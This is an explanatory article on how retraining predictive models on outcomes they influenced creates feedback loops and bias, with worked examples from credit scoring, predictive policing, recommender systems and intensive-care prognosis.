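# Retraining models on user outcomes: how feedback loops amplify bias, and how supervised retraining guards against it

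## How a model comes to be trained on its own consequences

A predictive model is a program that uses known information to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient will survive, or which answer a user will like. Its developers fit it to past examples. Each example pairs features, such as income and payment history, with a label, which is the answer the model is trained to predict. Because conditions change, organisations usually retrain the model, often on what happened after people used the earlier version.

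An outcome is whatever an organisation records after somebody has used a model's output, such as a loan default, a death, an accepted edit or a thumbs-up. When outcomes serve as labels, the model's earlier outputs have already influenced the answers that the next version must reproduce. This influence of a model's outputs on its later training data is called a feedback loop, a term the European Union's AI Act also uses. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) finds the same structure in lending, where policies alter the repayment data behind later credit models, and in language models that generate and select their own training examples, which alters what their successors learn.

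### Once round the cycle with a lender

The cycle starts with who applies, before the model computes anything. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into blocks, the first of which is this sampling of individuals. If a lender has rejected most applicants from one district for years, other residents may stop applying, and the lender will then have few records of people from that district, whether or not they would have repaid.

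Next, the lender collects features of each applicant that stand in for creditworthiness, which it cannot observe directly. Upstart, an American company whose models score loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions, uses over 2,500 variables in its personal-loan model, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2024. Having many variables does not guarantee a fair measurement, and if an important feature is systematically too low for one group, the error carries through to every later step.

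The model uses an applicant's features to predict the probability of repayment, and a rule turns that prediction into a decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest rule, which applies one threshold to everybody. Real lenders add other criteria. Staff may reject an applicant with a good score because of a court judgment for debt, an example that *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) takes from earlier research. Upstart's partner banks set "hard" criteria, such as a minimum credit score, which Upstart applies before its underwriting models receive any information. Most denials on the platform come from these criteria. An analyst retraining the model can partly allow for refusals based on features on file, but if a refusal was based on something the file omits, nobody can tell how the people missing from the training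 data differ from the rest.

A lender sets the price of a loan as well as deciding whether to approve it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that customers with a high predicted risk may get a higher interest rate, which itself makes default more likely. The lender can also influence repayment after making the loan. Upstart uses a model to pick out borrowers for early contact, and offers hardship options to some who miss payments. A repayment record therefore reflects the price of the loan and any help the borrower received, as well as the borrower's reliability.

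Someone must also decide what counts as an outcome. At Monedo, a lender whose Spanish microloans Kozodoi and colleagues studied, a loan was "bad" if the borrower was delinquent for at least three consecutive months, so a borrower who fell two months behind and then recovered did not count as bad. A lender observes borrowers for less time when they repay early, and it has no repayment record for applicants it rejected.

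The features and outcomes of accepted borrowers enter the training set. The lender Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, which allows a comparison between the borrowers it normally accepts and applicants in general. Of the 39,579 loans it accepted in the normal way, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of those in the random sample.

Finally, the lender fits a new version of the model and deploys it, and the cycle begins again. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds of this "acceptance loop". In each round, the program generated applicants from the same unchanging population, accepted those with a low predicted risk, revealed their outcomes and retrained the model on all the accepted cases so far. The model improved because its data grew, but it never caught up with an ideal version that had access to everyone's outcome. On average, the share of the loans it would accept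 that went bad was about six percentage points higher. A lender would not have known this from testing the model on previously accepted applicants, where the share of bad loans among those it chose appeared to be 1.4%. On a representative sample, the true figure was about 21%.

Ordinary estimation error travels round the loop too. Gao and colleagues split it in two. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the models that unlimited data would give in two successive rounds, m₁ and m₂ the models that the lender actually fits, and G(m) the best possible model for the data that arise when m is in use. Then

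m₂ − θ₂ = [m₂ − G(m₁)] + [G(m₁) − G(θ₁)].

The left bracket is the sampling error of the newest batch, and the right bracket is the previous round's error, which has changed the data. Confidence intervals that account only for the first error can be much too narrow, and repeated retraining did not fix this in the experiments.

### Drift from outside and drift from the model

Organisations retrain because of drift, a change in the data over time. Covariate drift is a change in the inputs a model receives, such as a rise in the share of self-employed applicants. Concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. For example, after a rise in unemployment, applicants with the same income and payment history default more often. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) instead uses "concept drift" for any change in the process behind the data, and calls a change in how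 inputs relate to outcomes "concept shift".

The cause of the drift matters more than its name. A pandemic or a financial crisis would change a lender's data whatever software it ran, but using a model also changes data. Fybish and Susnjak give hospital examples of both kinds of cause. An ageing population changes the mix of patients from outside. A triage model may change which patients arrive, which is covariate drift caused by the hospital itself. A model that flags patients at risk of readmission changes the relation between features and outcome, because it prompts follow-up care that keeps those patients at home. These causes can look the same on a chart of falling accuracy, but only the ageing population is a change that happens independently of the model.

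### Five places where a decision feeds back

Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops by which part of the pipeline the decision alters. They checked the scheme against 24 papers on fairness in repeated decisions. Fybish and Susnjak use it in their review.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward next time | Non-native speakers abandon a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so new recordings come from native speakers |
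| Individual | The person's real characteristics | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | The measured characteristics | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it |
| Model | Which cases enter the training or test data | An employer learns about the skills only of the candidates it hired |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

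All five loops can run at once in lending. People may also deliberately exploit a loop. For example, an applicant might open several credit lines to look more creditworthy without becoming so.

The loops damage data in different ways. Sampling and model loops can leave some groups out of it. Individual loops can widen real differences between groups, which accurate data will then record. Feature and outcome loops can pull measurements away from the trait they are meant to capture. This damage isn't inevitable, and a loop can also correct an error. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users, and in one run a sampling loop cut one group from 504 users to 89. In another run, the system began by underestimating one group's interest in an item, and a feature loop removed the error as new observations came in. The rules were illustrative (in the sampling run, a user who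 gets no recommendation leaves at once), so the sizes of these effects mean little, but their opposite directions are a reason not to treat every feedback loop as a fault.

The model loop exists only if the decision determines whether a case enters the data. If an organisation adds both the features and the outcome of every case, regardless of the decision, there is no model loop, however often it retrains.

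Lenders can seldom meet this condition, since a refused applicant has no loan to repay, but they can get closer to it. For a version called Model 25, released at the end of 2025, the company in the earlier example matched its records of past applicants to similar loans that those people had taken elsewhere. Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* puts the gain in accuracy at more than 100 times as large on loans the company had not previously won. The figure is a ratio in a letter to shareholders, given without the underlying accuracies, but a large gain on those loans is what one would expect if the missing cases had been the problem. Some selection remains, because another lender had approved those applicants. Even complete records would not end the other loops. If a high interest rate drives borrowers into default, a lender that observes every loan in the country will still record defaults that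 its pricing helped to cause.

### Reinforcing loops and dampening loops

Engineers call a feedback loop positive, or reinforcing, when it amplifies the effect of an input, and negative, or balancing, when it weakens that effect. Neither term is a value judgment, although some writers use "negative" to mean harmful.

A reinforcing loop can entrench a model's mistakes. Suppose a lender's model overestimates the risk of some group. The lender charges its members more, more of them default, and those defaults confirm the overestimate in the next version's training data. A reinforcing loop can also make a model look increasingly accurate. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, expect such loops where people rely heavily on predictions and follow them closely. If buyers and sellers of houses settle at the price a model predicts,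 for example, the next training set contains the old prediction instead of an independent price. The model's errors, the differences between actual and predicted prices, then shrink towards zero, although nobody has learned anything new about houses. The same mathematics also allows errors to spread without limit, which would give a warning, but most monitoring would count shrinking errors as success.

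In a dampening loop, a prediction prompts an action that prevents the predicted harm. This becomes a problem when someone retrains the model on the resulting data. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example about influenza. Risk assessments lead to widespread vaccination, the measured risk falls, and an analyst who fits a new model to the new data may conclude that vaccination is unnecessary. Retraining can also distort the effect of a single feature. Suppose a risk score shows that a drug makes emergency admission more likely, and doctors take their patients off it. A new score fitted to the old prescriptions and the later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger.

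Suppose a model is repeatedly updated on patients whose untreated risk of admission is 60%, and doctors remove a share of that risk equal to the model's score. The original score is 60%, so doctors remove 60% of the risk, and the next version gives a score of 24%. Doctors then do less, so the score rises to about 46%, falls to 33%, and gradually approaches 37.5%. This is the risk that remains after doctors respond to a score of 37.5%, so a doctor who took it for the untreated risk would badly underestimate it. If doctors instead treat only patients who score above 40%, and treatment cuts the risk to 20%, the score never settles and alternates between 60% and 20%.

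Liley and colleagues prove that both patterns can occur when responses are smooth, assuming each new score fits its data perfectly. Which one occurs depends on how strongly the resulting risk reacts to a change in the score. They also construct a case in which the fitting method improves from one version to the next while accuracy in use gets worse, so an organisation might reject the better method.

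A model can stop changing under retraining and still be wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish two properties. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that its own use produces leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data that the other model's use would produce. In general, neither property implies the other. Pagan and colleagues simulated an outcome loop in which recommendations raised or lowered the chance of a click. The retrained model settled, but its estimate of users' real interests stayed off by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

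### Two questions about any pipeline

The same retraining code can follow a real change in the world or entrench a model's mistakes. The two cases differ in whether the labels come from outside the model's influence and whether anything can stop the update.

Supervised drift correction means retraining a model to follow a real change, using labels that somebody has checked independently of the model, with an update that a person or a test can block. Blind self-reinforcement means retraining a model on outcomes it shaped itself, with no outside evidence to reveal the error. "Supervised" has a narrower meaning here than in textbooks, where it covers any training on labelled examples. A credit model fitted only to the lender's own past loans is supervised in the textbook sense, but retraining it may still be blind self-reinforcement.

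Many pipelines will fall somewhere between the two, and the answers depend on each other. If the lender in the acceptance loop had required a manager to approve every new version, the manager would have seen a bad-loan rate of 1.4%, measured on accepted applicants, and approved it. The power to refuse an update helps little when the evidence for refusing comes from inside the loop. Good labels are not enough either if updates are installed automatically overnight, because a broken data feed can then affect borrowers before anyone has checked. The model's influence on the labels is also a matter of degree. It has less influence on the outcomes of other lenders' loans than on those of the lender's own, and less still on those of randomly approved loans. But random approval is expensive, and about two thirds of the loans Monedo approved this way went bad.

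Never retraining a model is not a safe default, because the conditions it was fitted to keep changing. Liley and colleagues expect most predictive algorithms to need updating or replacement in time, and there is also direct evidence that retraining helps. A model that isn't retrained also keeps driving decisions, so it still shapes the records from which its eventual successor will learn.

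## Outcomes recorded only where the model chose to look

A decision can distort a training set by determining which cases have an outcome. A rejected applicant never repays or defaults, an unpatrolled street yields no patrol reports, and an item that a website never displays gets no clicks. Outcomes that exist only for the cases a model or its users chose to act on are called selective labels. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of reoffending, which the authorities can observe only in the prisoners they release. Earlier decisions determine where the gaps in such data are, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't fill them.

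### Rejected loan applicants

When labels are selective, retraining can correct a lender's estimate of default risk if it is too low, but not if it is so high that the lender refuses to lend. Suppose that employees and freelancers who apply for loans both have a true default rate of 10%, but a lender's model estimates 5% for employees and 20% for freelancers. The lender approves any group with an estimate below 15%, so it lends only to employees. About 10% of them default, and retraining corrects the 5% estimate. Freelancers never get the chance to repay a loan, so the 20% estimate stays the same however often the lender retrains the model.

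Missing outcomes can also make a model too optimistic. Suppose loan officers used to accept low-income applicants only after a reassuring interview, and nobody recorded the interviews in the database. The low-income borrowers in the training data will have repaid unusually well, so a model trained on them will underestimate the risk of low-income applicants in general. The lender will discover the error when it approves more of these applicants and loses money on the loans.

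Monedo's random sample showed that its screening kept out many people who would have defaulted, but the company could not tell from its ordinary records which refusals were wrong. Analysts sometimes guess the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. If the guesses come from the current model, freelancers enter the training set as probable defaulters because the model already rated them that way. New information about them has to come from elsewhere, such as another lender's records or a few loans approved at random.

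### Two districts and a hundred patrols

A lender knows which outcomes it lacks, because a refused applicant's file has no repayment history. Crime counts don't show where crime went unrecorded, because a street with no crime and a street with plenty of crime but no patrols can both have a count of zero. A model fitted to the counts treats the two streets alike.

Suppose a police department divides 100 patrols a day between two districts, North and South, and a patrol in either has a 10% chance of finding an incident. Past records show 60 incidents in North and 40 in South, perhaps because the department used to patrol North more. If it now allocates each day's patrols in proportion to the records, 60 patrols in North find 6 incidents on average, and 40 in South find 4. The record becomes 66 to 44, which is still 60:40. After 100 days it is about 660 to 440. The department then has eleven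 times as much data, but the records overstate North's share of incidents by as much as they did at the start.

Concentrating the patrols makes the error grow. If all 100 go to whichever district has more recorded incidents, the record gains 10 incidents a day from North and none from South. North's share of the record rises from 60% to 80% in ten days and exceeds 96% after a hundred.

Commercial software has tended to work more like this second rule. PredPol, an American company later renamed Geolitica, sold a program that divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and flags those with the highest predicted risk. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) describes a deployment in which the program flagged 24 boxes per district on each shift, so the box ranked 25th got no extra attention even if its score was almost as high.

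Now suppose the districts differ, with a 12% chance of an incident per patrol in North and 10% in South. North then has about 55% of the incidents. Under proportional allocation, its 60 patrols find 7.2 incidents on the first day and South's 40 find 4, so North's share of the record rises. North then gets more patrols, and its share drifts towards 100%.

How fast it drifts depends on whether the department keeps old data. If it keeps every record, North reaches 75% after a little over 14 months but needs more than 700 years to reach 90%. If it fits each new version of the model only to incidents found since the last one, the ratio of North's records to South's grows by a fifth each round, and North passes 90% after ten rounds. Dropping old data is a standard response to drift, but here it speeds up the loop because the old records were the only thing slowing it.

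### The urn model and its correction

Ensign and colleagues prove these results with an urn model from probability theory. The urn holds red balls for one area and black balls for the other, in proportion to past records. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer finds an incident there, they add another ball of the same colour.

When crime rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a value that depends on chance and on the starting balls, not on the true crime rate. This long-run share follows a Beta(r, b) distribution, where r and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, red ends up between 50% and 70% in about 95% of runs. If it starts with 6 and 4, the spread is three times as wide, so a few lucky finds in the first weeks can set the allocation permanently. When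 the rates are unequal, the higher-crime area's share of the balls approaches 100% with probability 1, even if the rates are 11% and 10%.

That result assumes that all records come from patrols, whereas residents also report crimes, wherever the police happen to be. Ensign and colleagues therefore give patrol finds a weight w and residents' reports a weight 1 − w. If both pick up incidents in proportion to the true rates, a in North and b in South, their solution is equivalent to the following condition on s, North's long-run share of the record:

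s = a(1 − w + ws) / [a(1 − w + ws) + b(1 − ws)].

With rates of 12% and 10%, the condition gives these values:

| Weight on patrol finds (w) | North's long-run share of the record |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5% (the true share) |
| 0.5 | 56.8% |
| 0.75 | 61.0% |
| 0.9 | 71.3% |
| 1 | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that residents' reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it. The table shows how much the remaining error depends on the mix of residents' reports and patrol discoveries. The error would be small for a department that mostly records burglaries reported by victims, but could be very large for one that mostly records what its own patrols find. The error also grows with the real difference between the districts, which is a problem because a department has most to gain from prediction when its districts differ. With rates of 20% and 10% and equal weights, North's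 share settles at 73% instead of 67%.

The department can correct for this by discarding some of the incidents its patrols find. If 60% of patrols go to North, it discards 60% of the incidents found there and 40% of those found in South. With 100 patrols and a rate of 10% in both districts, it keeps 2.4 of North's 6 incidents and 2.4 of South's 4, so the new data are even. If North's rate is 12%, it keeps 2.88 incidents from North and 2.4 from South, which gives North its true share of about 55%. Incidents reported by residents don't need this filter. The filter works on the prediction software's inputs, so the department doesn't need access to the software's internals. Weighting each incident patrols find by the inverse of its chance of being observed has the same effect without discarding data.

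Both versions need some patrols in every district. If all patrols go to North, the rule discards everything they find, and South produces no records to keep.

Ensign and colleagues tested the urns on drug-crime data for Oakland, California, from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). The two regions with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, and their estimated true rates were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the busier one should have received 56.7% of the police. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software that drops old crime data. Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 days each, the uncorrected urn converged on sending all the police to the busier region, while the corrected urn appeared to settle on the right share.

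They then simulated a year of PredPol's published algorithm 300 times, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of data. Without the correction, its allocation varied widely from run to run. The correction kept the allocation around the right value, though it was still noisy.

The urn is a simplified model with only two areas, in which patrols never prevent crime. Ensign and colleagues also assume that patrols and residents detect crime in proportion to its true rate, and they acknowledge considerable evidence against this assumption. If people in South distrust the police and report crime half as often as people in North, the filter cannot correct for the difference, because the missing reports were never in the data.

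### Drug arrests in Oakland

Showing that police records misrepresent crime requires another measure of crime. Lum and Isaac chose drug use because public health researchers survey it. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents matching Oakland's demographics, to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid. The estimated rate of use was fairly uniform across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in two largely non-white and low-income areas, West Oakland and International Boulevard, which had about 200 times as many as places outside them.

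Next they ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records and counted how often it would have flagged each square on each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. This result shows a model reproducing a pattern that police had already created, without a feedback loop.

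In a second simulation, whenever the algorithm flagged a square, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes observed there by 20% and added the extra crimes to the next day's data. This made the gap in predicted crime between flagged and unflagged squares wider than in a run without the extra crimes. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in any real city.

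One objection to the Oakland analysis is that PredPol did not predict drug crime. The company told Mic that it left drug offences out because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, add that most such systems use crimes reported by the public, such as burglary and robbery. Any feedback loop would then favour places where people call for help. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data covered all recorded drug incidents, including those that led to no arrest, and that willingness to report crime also varies between neighbourhoods.

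The objection does limit what the Oakland figures can show, so "twice the rate" is not a forecast for software that predicts burglaries. But reported crime is not a neutral measure either. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which districts where victims were less likely to report crimes got fewer predicted hotspots than their actual crime warranted. The simulation did not include police behaviour, and the labels were selective because they depended on which crimes residents reported.

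Critics also question the baseline, since people may use drugs away from home. Lum answers that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. That is plausible, though estimates based on a national survey are still imprecise for Oakland. The feedback simulation doesn't depend on those estimates, because it starts from the police records and measures only how extra discoveries affect later predictions.

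Brantingham and colleagues used data from a field experiment in Los Angeles. The Markup (2021), an American news organisation, points out that PredPol's founders conducted this research. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a map with twenty target boxes each day. The map came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days (p = 0.70). Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', but there was also more crime there. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third.

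The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts' maps to the algorithm's did not immediately change who got arrested, but it is weak evidence about feedback. The method changed from day to day within the same division, so if the algorithm's patrols had distorted the crime records, the analysts would have had access to those records too. A slow build-up of bias would have affected both sides of the comparison. The study also cannot show whether the analysts' maps were fair to begin with. It concludes that "pessimism may be warranted" if the inputs were arrests or discretionary offences, which is the case most relevant to selective labels.

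### Evidence from systems in use

Jabri studied the use of PredPol in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. On 20 November 2019, the department added two kinds of burglary to the list of crimes used for prediction. The software kept computing boxes from the old list but didn't send them to officers. Jabri compared these boxes with boxes from the same list that officers had received before the change, controlling for past crime.

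Delivering a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 9.3. It also increased calls about gunshots by about 0.5 per 1,000, roughly doubling them. The software used gunshot calls as an input, so this is the urn's mechanism in a real deployment: police presence produces records that raise the predicted risk of the same place. For robbery or car theft the loop works in the opposite direction, because patrols that deter crime lead to fewer records. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the model. In this jurisdiction the fall was more than five times as large as the rise, so the patrols probably removed more input data than they added, although the serious crimes included burglaries that the old list had left out. Jabri had no data on where officers went.

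The flagged boxes also changed too often for a complete runaway feedback loop. Between May 2019 and March 2020, the old list included 1,924 different boxes for the day shift. Almost half appeared on fewer than six days, and only about 6% appeared on more than 100. Patrols could still have concentrated on one neighbourhood while the flags moved between its boxes, and these counts can't rule that out.

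Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting in January 2019, using the city's real crime records. If k officers were in a neighbourhood where a crime occurred, they detected it with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ. Only detected crimes entered the next day's data, except in runs with residents' reports, where 40% of all crimes were also added. The study compared PredPol's algorithm with simple maps of past crime clusters, which represented traditional "hot spots" policing. The eight settings tested varied the number of officers, the type of crime and the use of residents' reports.

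PredPol's algorithm did better on average. It led to the highest share of detected crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods. But its distribution of police across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for maps based on the last month of crime and three for maps that used a year or more. The difference between the maps fits the North and South arithmetic, where using a longer crime record slows the loop. A short pilot could miss these trends and favour a method that does worse over several years.

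In Baltimore, PredPol's algorithm shifted police towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but usually towards White ones when it used records of all crimes. The shift could also fade and return as the pattern of reported crime changed. A loop of this kind amplifies existing differences in recorded crime, and the neighbourhoods with the most recorded crime varied with the type of crime counted. But the simulation treats recorded crime as all crime, so if police had overlooked some neighbourhoods for decades, the study's "true" crime rates would be too low there.

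Police still use such systems, often under other names. In February 2025, Amnesty International reported that at least 33 British police forces, almost three quarters of the total, had used predictive tools. Amnesty argues, according to Computer Weekly's summary, that police data over-represent heavily policed communities and that predictions then bring those communities more policing. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites a West Midlands Police model for knife crime as a deployed example and lists feedback loops among the risks of hotspot prediction. According to Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who spoke at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), many of the early programmes in the United States ended or changed, but predictive analytics became part of ordinary police software.

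There is little evidence on how these systems behave over time. At the same workshop, Youngsub Lee presented a review of 161 studies, only six of which were randomised field tests. Those six measured whether crime or related harms fell, not whether the records became less accurate. The other 155 mostly checked predictions against past crime data. Selective labels undermine this check, because when the data come largely from patrols, a model can score well by predicting where the police used to go.

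A feedback loop also requires officers to follow the predictions, and often nobody knows whether they did. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed real PredPol output but could not establish whether officers had spent time in the flagged areas. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than 1% of the predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a reported crime. If officers ignore such predictions, the errors don't feed back through patrols, and the department is left with the simpler problem of having paid for a bad forecast.

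None of these studies follows a deployed system through years of predictions, patrols and retraining. The runaway loop has been proven to occur in certain models, and there is field evidence for one of its steps. The case for a large effect is weak for systems that rely mainly on victims' reports, but much stronger for offences that the police discover themselves.

### Items nobody saw

Recommender systems, which choose the films, songs or products that a website displays, have the same gap in their data on a far larger scale, because each user sees only a tiny part of the catalogue. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls the result "exposure bias". If a user hasn't clicked on an item, they may not be interested in it, or it may never have been shown to them.

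A platform can separate these cases by logging what it displayed, but this only partly solves the problem because people pay more attention to the top of a list. Suppose two films would each attract 10% of the people who notice them, and 60% of visitors notice the film in the top position while 20% notice the one further down. Out of 1,000 visitors, 60 will click on the top film and 20 on the other. A model retrained on clicks per display will rate the films at 6% and 2% and keep them in the same order. Dividing each rate by the share of visitors who noticed the film gives 10% for both, just as crime counts can be adjusted for patrols. This correction requires knowing how attention declines down the page, which the platform can't learn from films that always stay in the same position.

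The usual design of these models spreads the effect beyond single items. Matrix factorisation, which became the dominant method in the era of the Netflix Prize (opened in 2006), represents each user and each item by a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers. It predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Since the numbers are estimated from past interactions, an imbalance in who saw what affects them too. De Pasquale and colleagues review work showing that models trained on such logs can underestimate the appeal of niche subjects, of items that minority users like, and of creators who had little exposure before. Items with low estimates are ranked low, so they get few new interactions that could correct those estimates.

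Creators also adapt, because platforms promote whatever has already drawn engagement. Newcomers struggle to get noticed, and established creators move towards formats known to do well. Early clicks are valuable enough that some people buy fake ones from click farms, and these then enter the next training set as if they came from real users.

Better labels would not make exposure equal. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even a perfectly accurate model concentrates attention, because ranking turns small differences in score into large differences in visibility. If 12% of users like one film and 10% like another, and the platform always ranks the more popular film first, the other will get a share of exposure far below its 45% share of the interest. The ranking rule causes this gap, so a platform that wants to close it has to change the rule.

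When the problem is in the labels, a platform can fix it more easily than a bank can. A platform loses some clicks by showing an unfamiliar film to a few thousand people, but a lender has to risk the whole loan to find out whether an applicant it would have refused will repay.

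## Outcomes changed by acting on the prediction

A rejected applicant has no repayment record. In other cases the outcome is recorded, but people changed it by acting on the model's prediction, which researchers call a performative effect. A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if acting on it makes that outcome less likely. Retraining on these outcomes tends to produce a reinforcing loop in the self-fulfilling case and a dampening loop in the self-defeating one.

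Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, borrow a comparison from the writer Yuval Noah Harari. A rain forecast doesn't affect the rain, but a news report that oil will cost $20 more next week may set off a rush of buying that pushes the price past the forecast. Predictions about intensive-care patients are like the oil forecast because doctors use them to choose treatments, which affect whether the patients live.

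### A treatment withheld

Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that must decide who gets venovenous ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body when the lungs fail. ECMO is expensive and often causes complications, so the hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 estimates a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore withholds ECMO from them from 2020 to 2025, and they die. A model retrained on records from those years estimates their chance of survival at 0%.

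The original model's usefulness depends on how many of the earlier patients received ECMO, which is not given in the case. Suppose half of them did, 18% of those survived, and nobody survived without it. The average survival rate is then 9%, so the original model was accurate. But doctors deciding whether to offer ECMO need to know the chance of survival with it, which is 18%, well above their cut-off. The retrained model is also accurate, because patients in this group now always die, but it is even less useful for the decision.

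The loop also prevents the hospital from seeing medical progress. If better machines raised survival with ECMO from 18% to 30%, the improvement would not appear in the hospital's records, because no patients of this kind would receive ECMO. In this case, a performative effect has created selective labels.

Balcarcel and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption that a high risk of death means a treatment is futile. That may be true for a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, but a stem-cell recipient with an equally high risk may still benefit from ECMO. Fybish and Susnjak describe a starker self-fulfilling prediction, in which a high predicted risk of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

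### An alarm that works

The opposite case concerns patients on a general ward with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model predicts which of them will develop dangerously low blood pressure, a sign of septic shock, within six hours. Doctors respond to an alarm with fluids and hydrocortisone, and if these work, the patient's blood pressure never drops that low. The model then appears to exaggerate the risk when its predictions are compared with outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models which prompt the most effective treatment could therefore have the worst measured accuracy.

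Suppose 100 patients each have a true risk of 40%, the model scores them correctly, and it raises an alarm at 30% or more. Doctors treat 80 of the 100, and treatment halves the risk. Of the 80 treated patients, 16 go into shock, as do 8 of the 20 untreated ones. The observed rate is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%.

A model retrained on these outcomes will give the next patients of this kind a score of 24%. That is below the alarm threshold, so doctors stop giving the extra treatment and the rate of shock returns to 40%, which is 16 more cases per 100 patients than under the old model. Retraining on this newest batch returns the score to 40% and switches the alarm back on.

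Pooling old and new records makes the score steadier but doesn't solve the problem. With batches of equal size, the pooled score settles near the 30% threshold. Whenever it drops below the threshold, a batch of untreated patients pushes it up again. As a result, the alarm is active for about five batches in eight, and on average 30 patients in 100 go into shock instead of 24.

The records would also show 24% if the true risk had been 24% all along and the treatment did nothing, and lowering the score would then be right. Comparing treated with untreated patients helps show whether the treatment worked only if the two groups were otherwise alike, and doctors usually treat the sickest first. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated extra treatment of patients flagged by a published hospital model. The model's measured accuracy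 fell although its real predictive ability had not changed.

### How much accuracy a hospital could lose

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated the size of the damage by simulating what would happen if doctors acted on a model's predictions. They used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the resulting treatment worked.

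Sensitivity is the share of deaths the model flags, and specificity is the share of survivors it doesn't flag. Vaid and colleagues fixed sensitivity at 90%, so a worse model raises more false alarms. If specificity falls from 80% to 70%, for example, false alarms rise from 200 to 300 per 1,000 survivors.

A mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a simulated hospital used it and retrained it once. This probably happened because treatment saved some patients who had looked very ill, so the new training data linked signs of severe illness with survival. To catch 90% of deaths, the retrained model had to flag many more patients who would live.

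Using one model can also degrade another. When the simulated hospital used a model for acute kidney injury before building one for mortality, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so the hospital's records had changed before anyone predicted mortality. A developer who checks only their own model's history would miss this.

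In the remaining scenario, the hospital used both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. This can happen without retraining, because once doctors act on the kidney prediction, the patient's condition changes and the mortality prediction is out of date. The hospital could recompute the mortality prediction from fresh measurements, but these can be costly or impractical to collect, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

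The ranges are wide because they cover many combinations of how well treatments work and how often doctors follow advice, and hospitals seldom know either in advance. The simulation covered only models that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data. It is good evidence that one round of retraining can do serious harm, but it can't show how often real hospitals are near the bad end of the range. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when a model was used.

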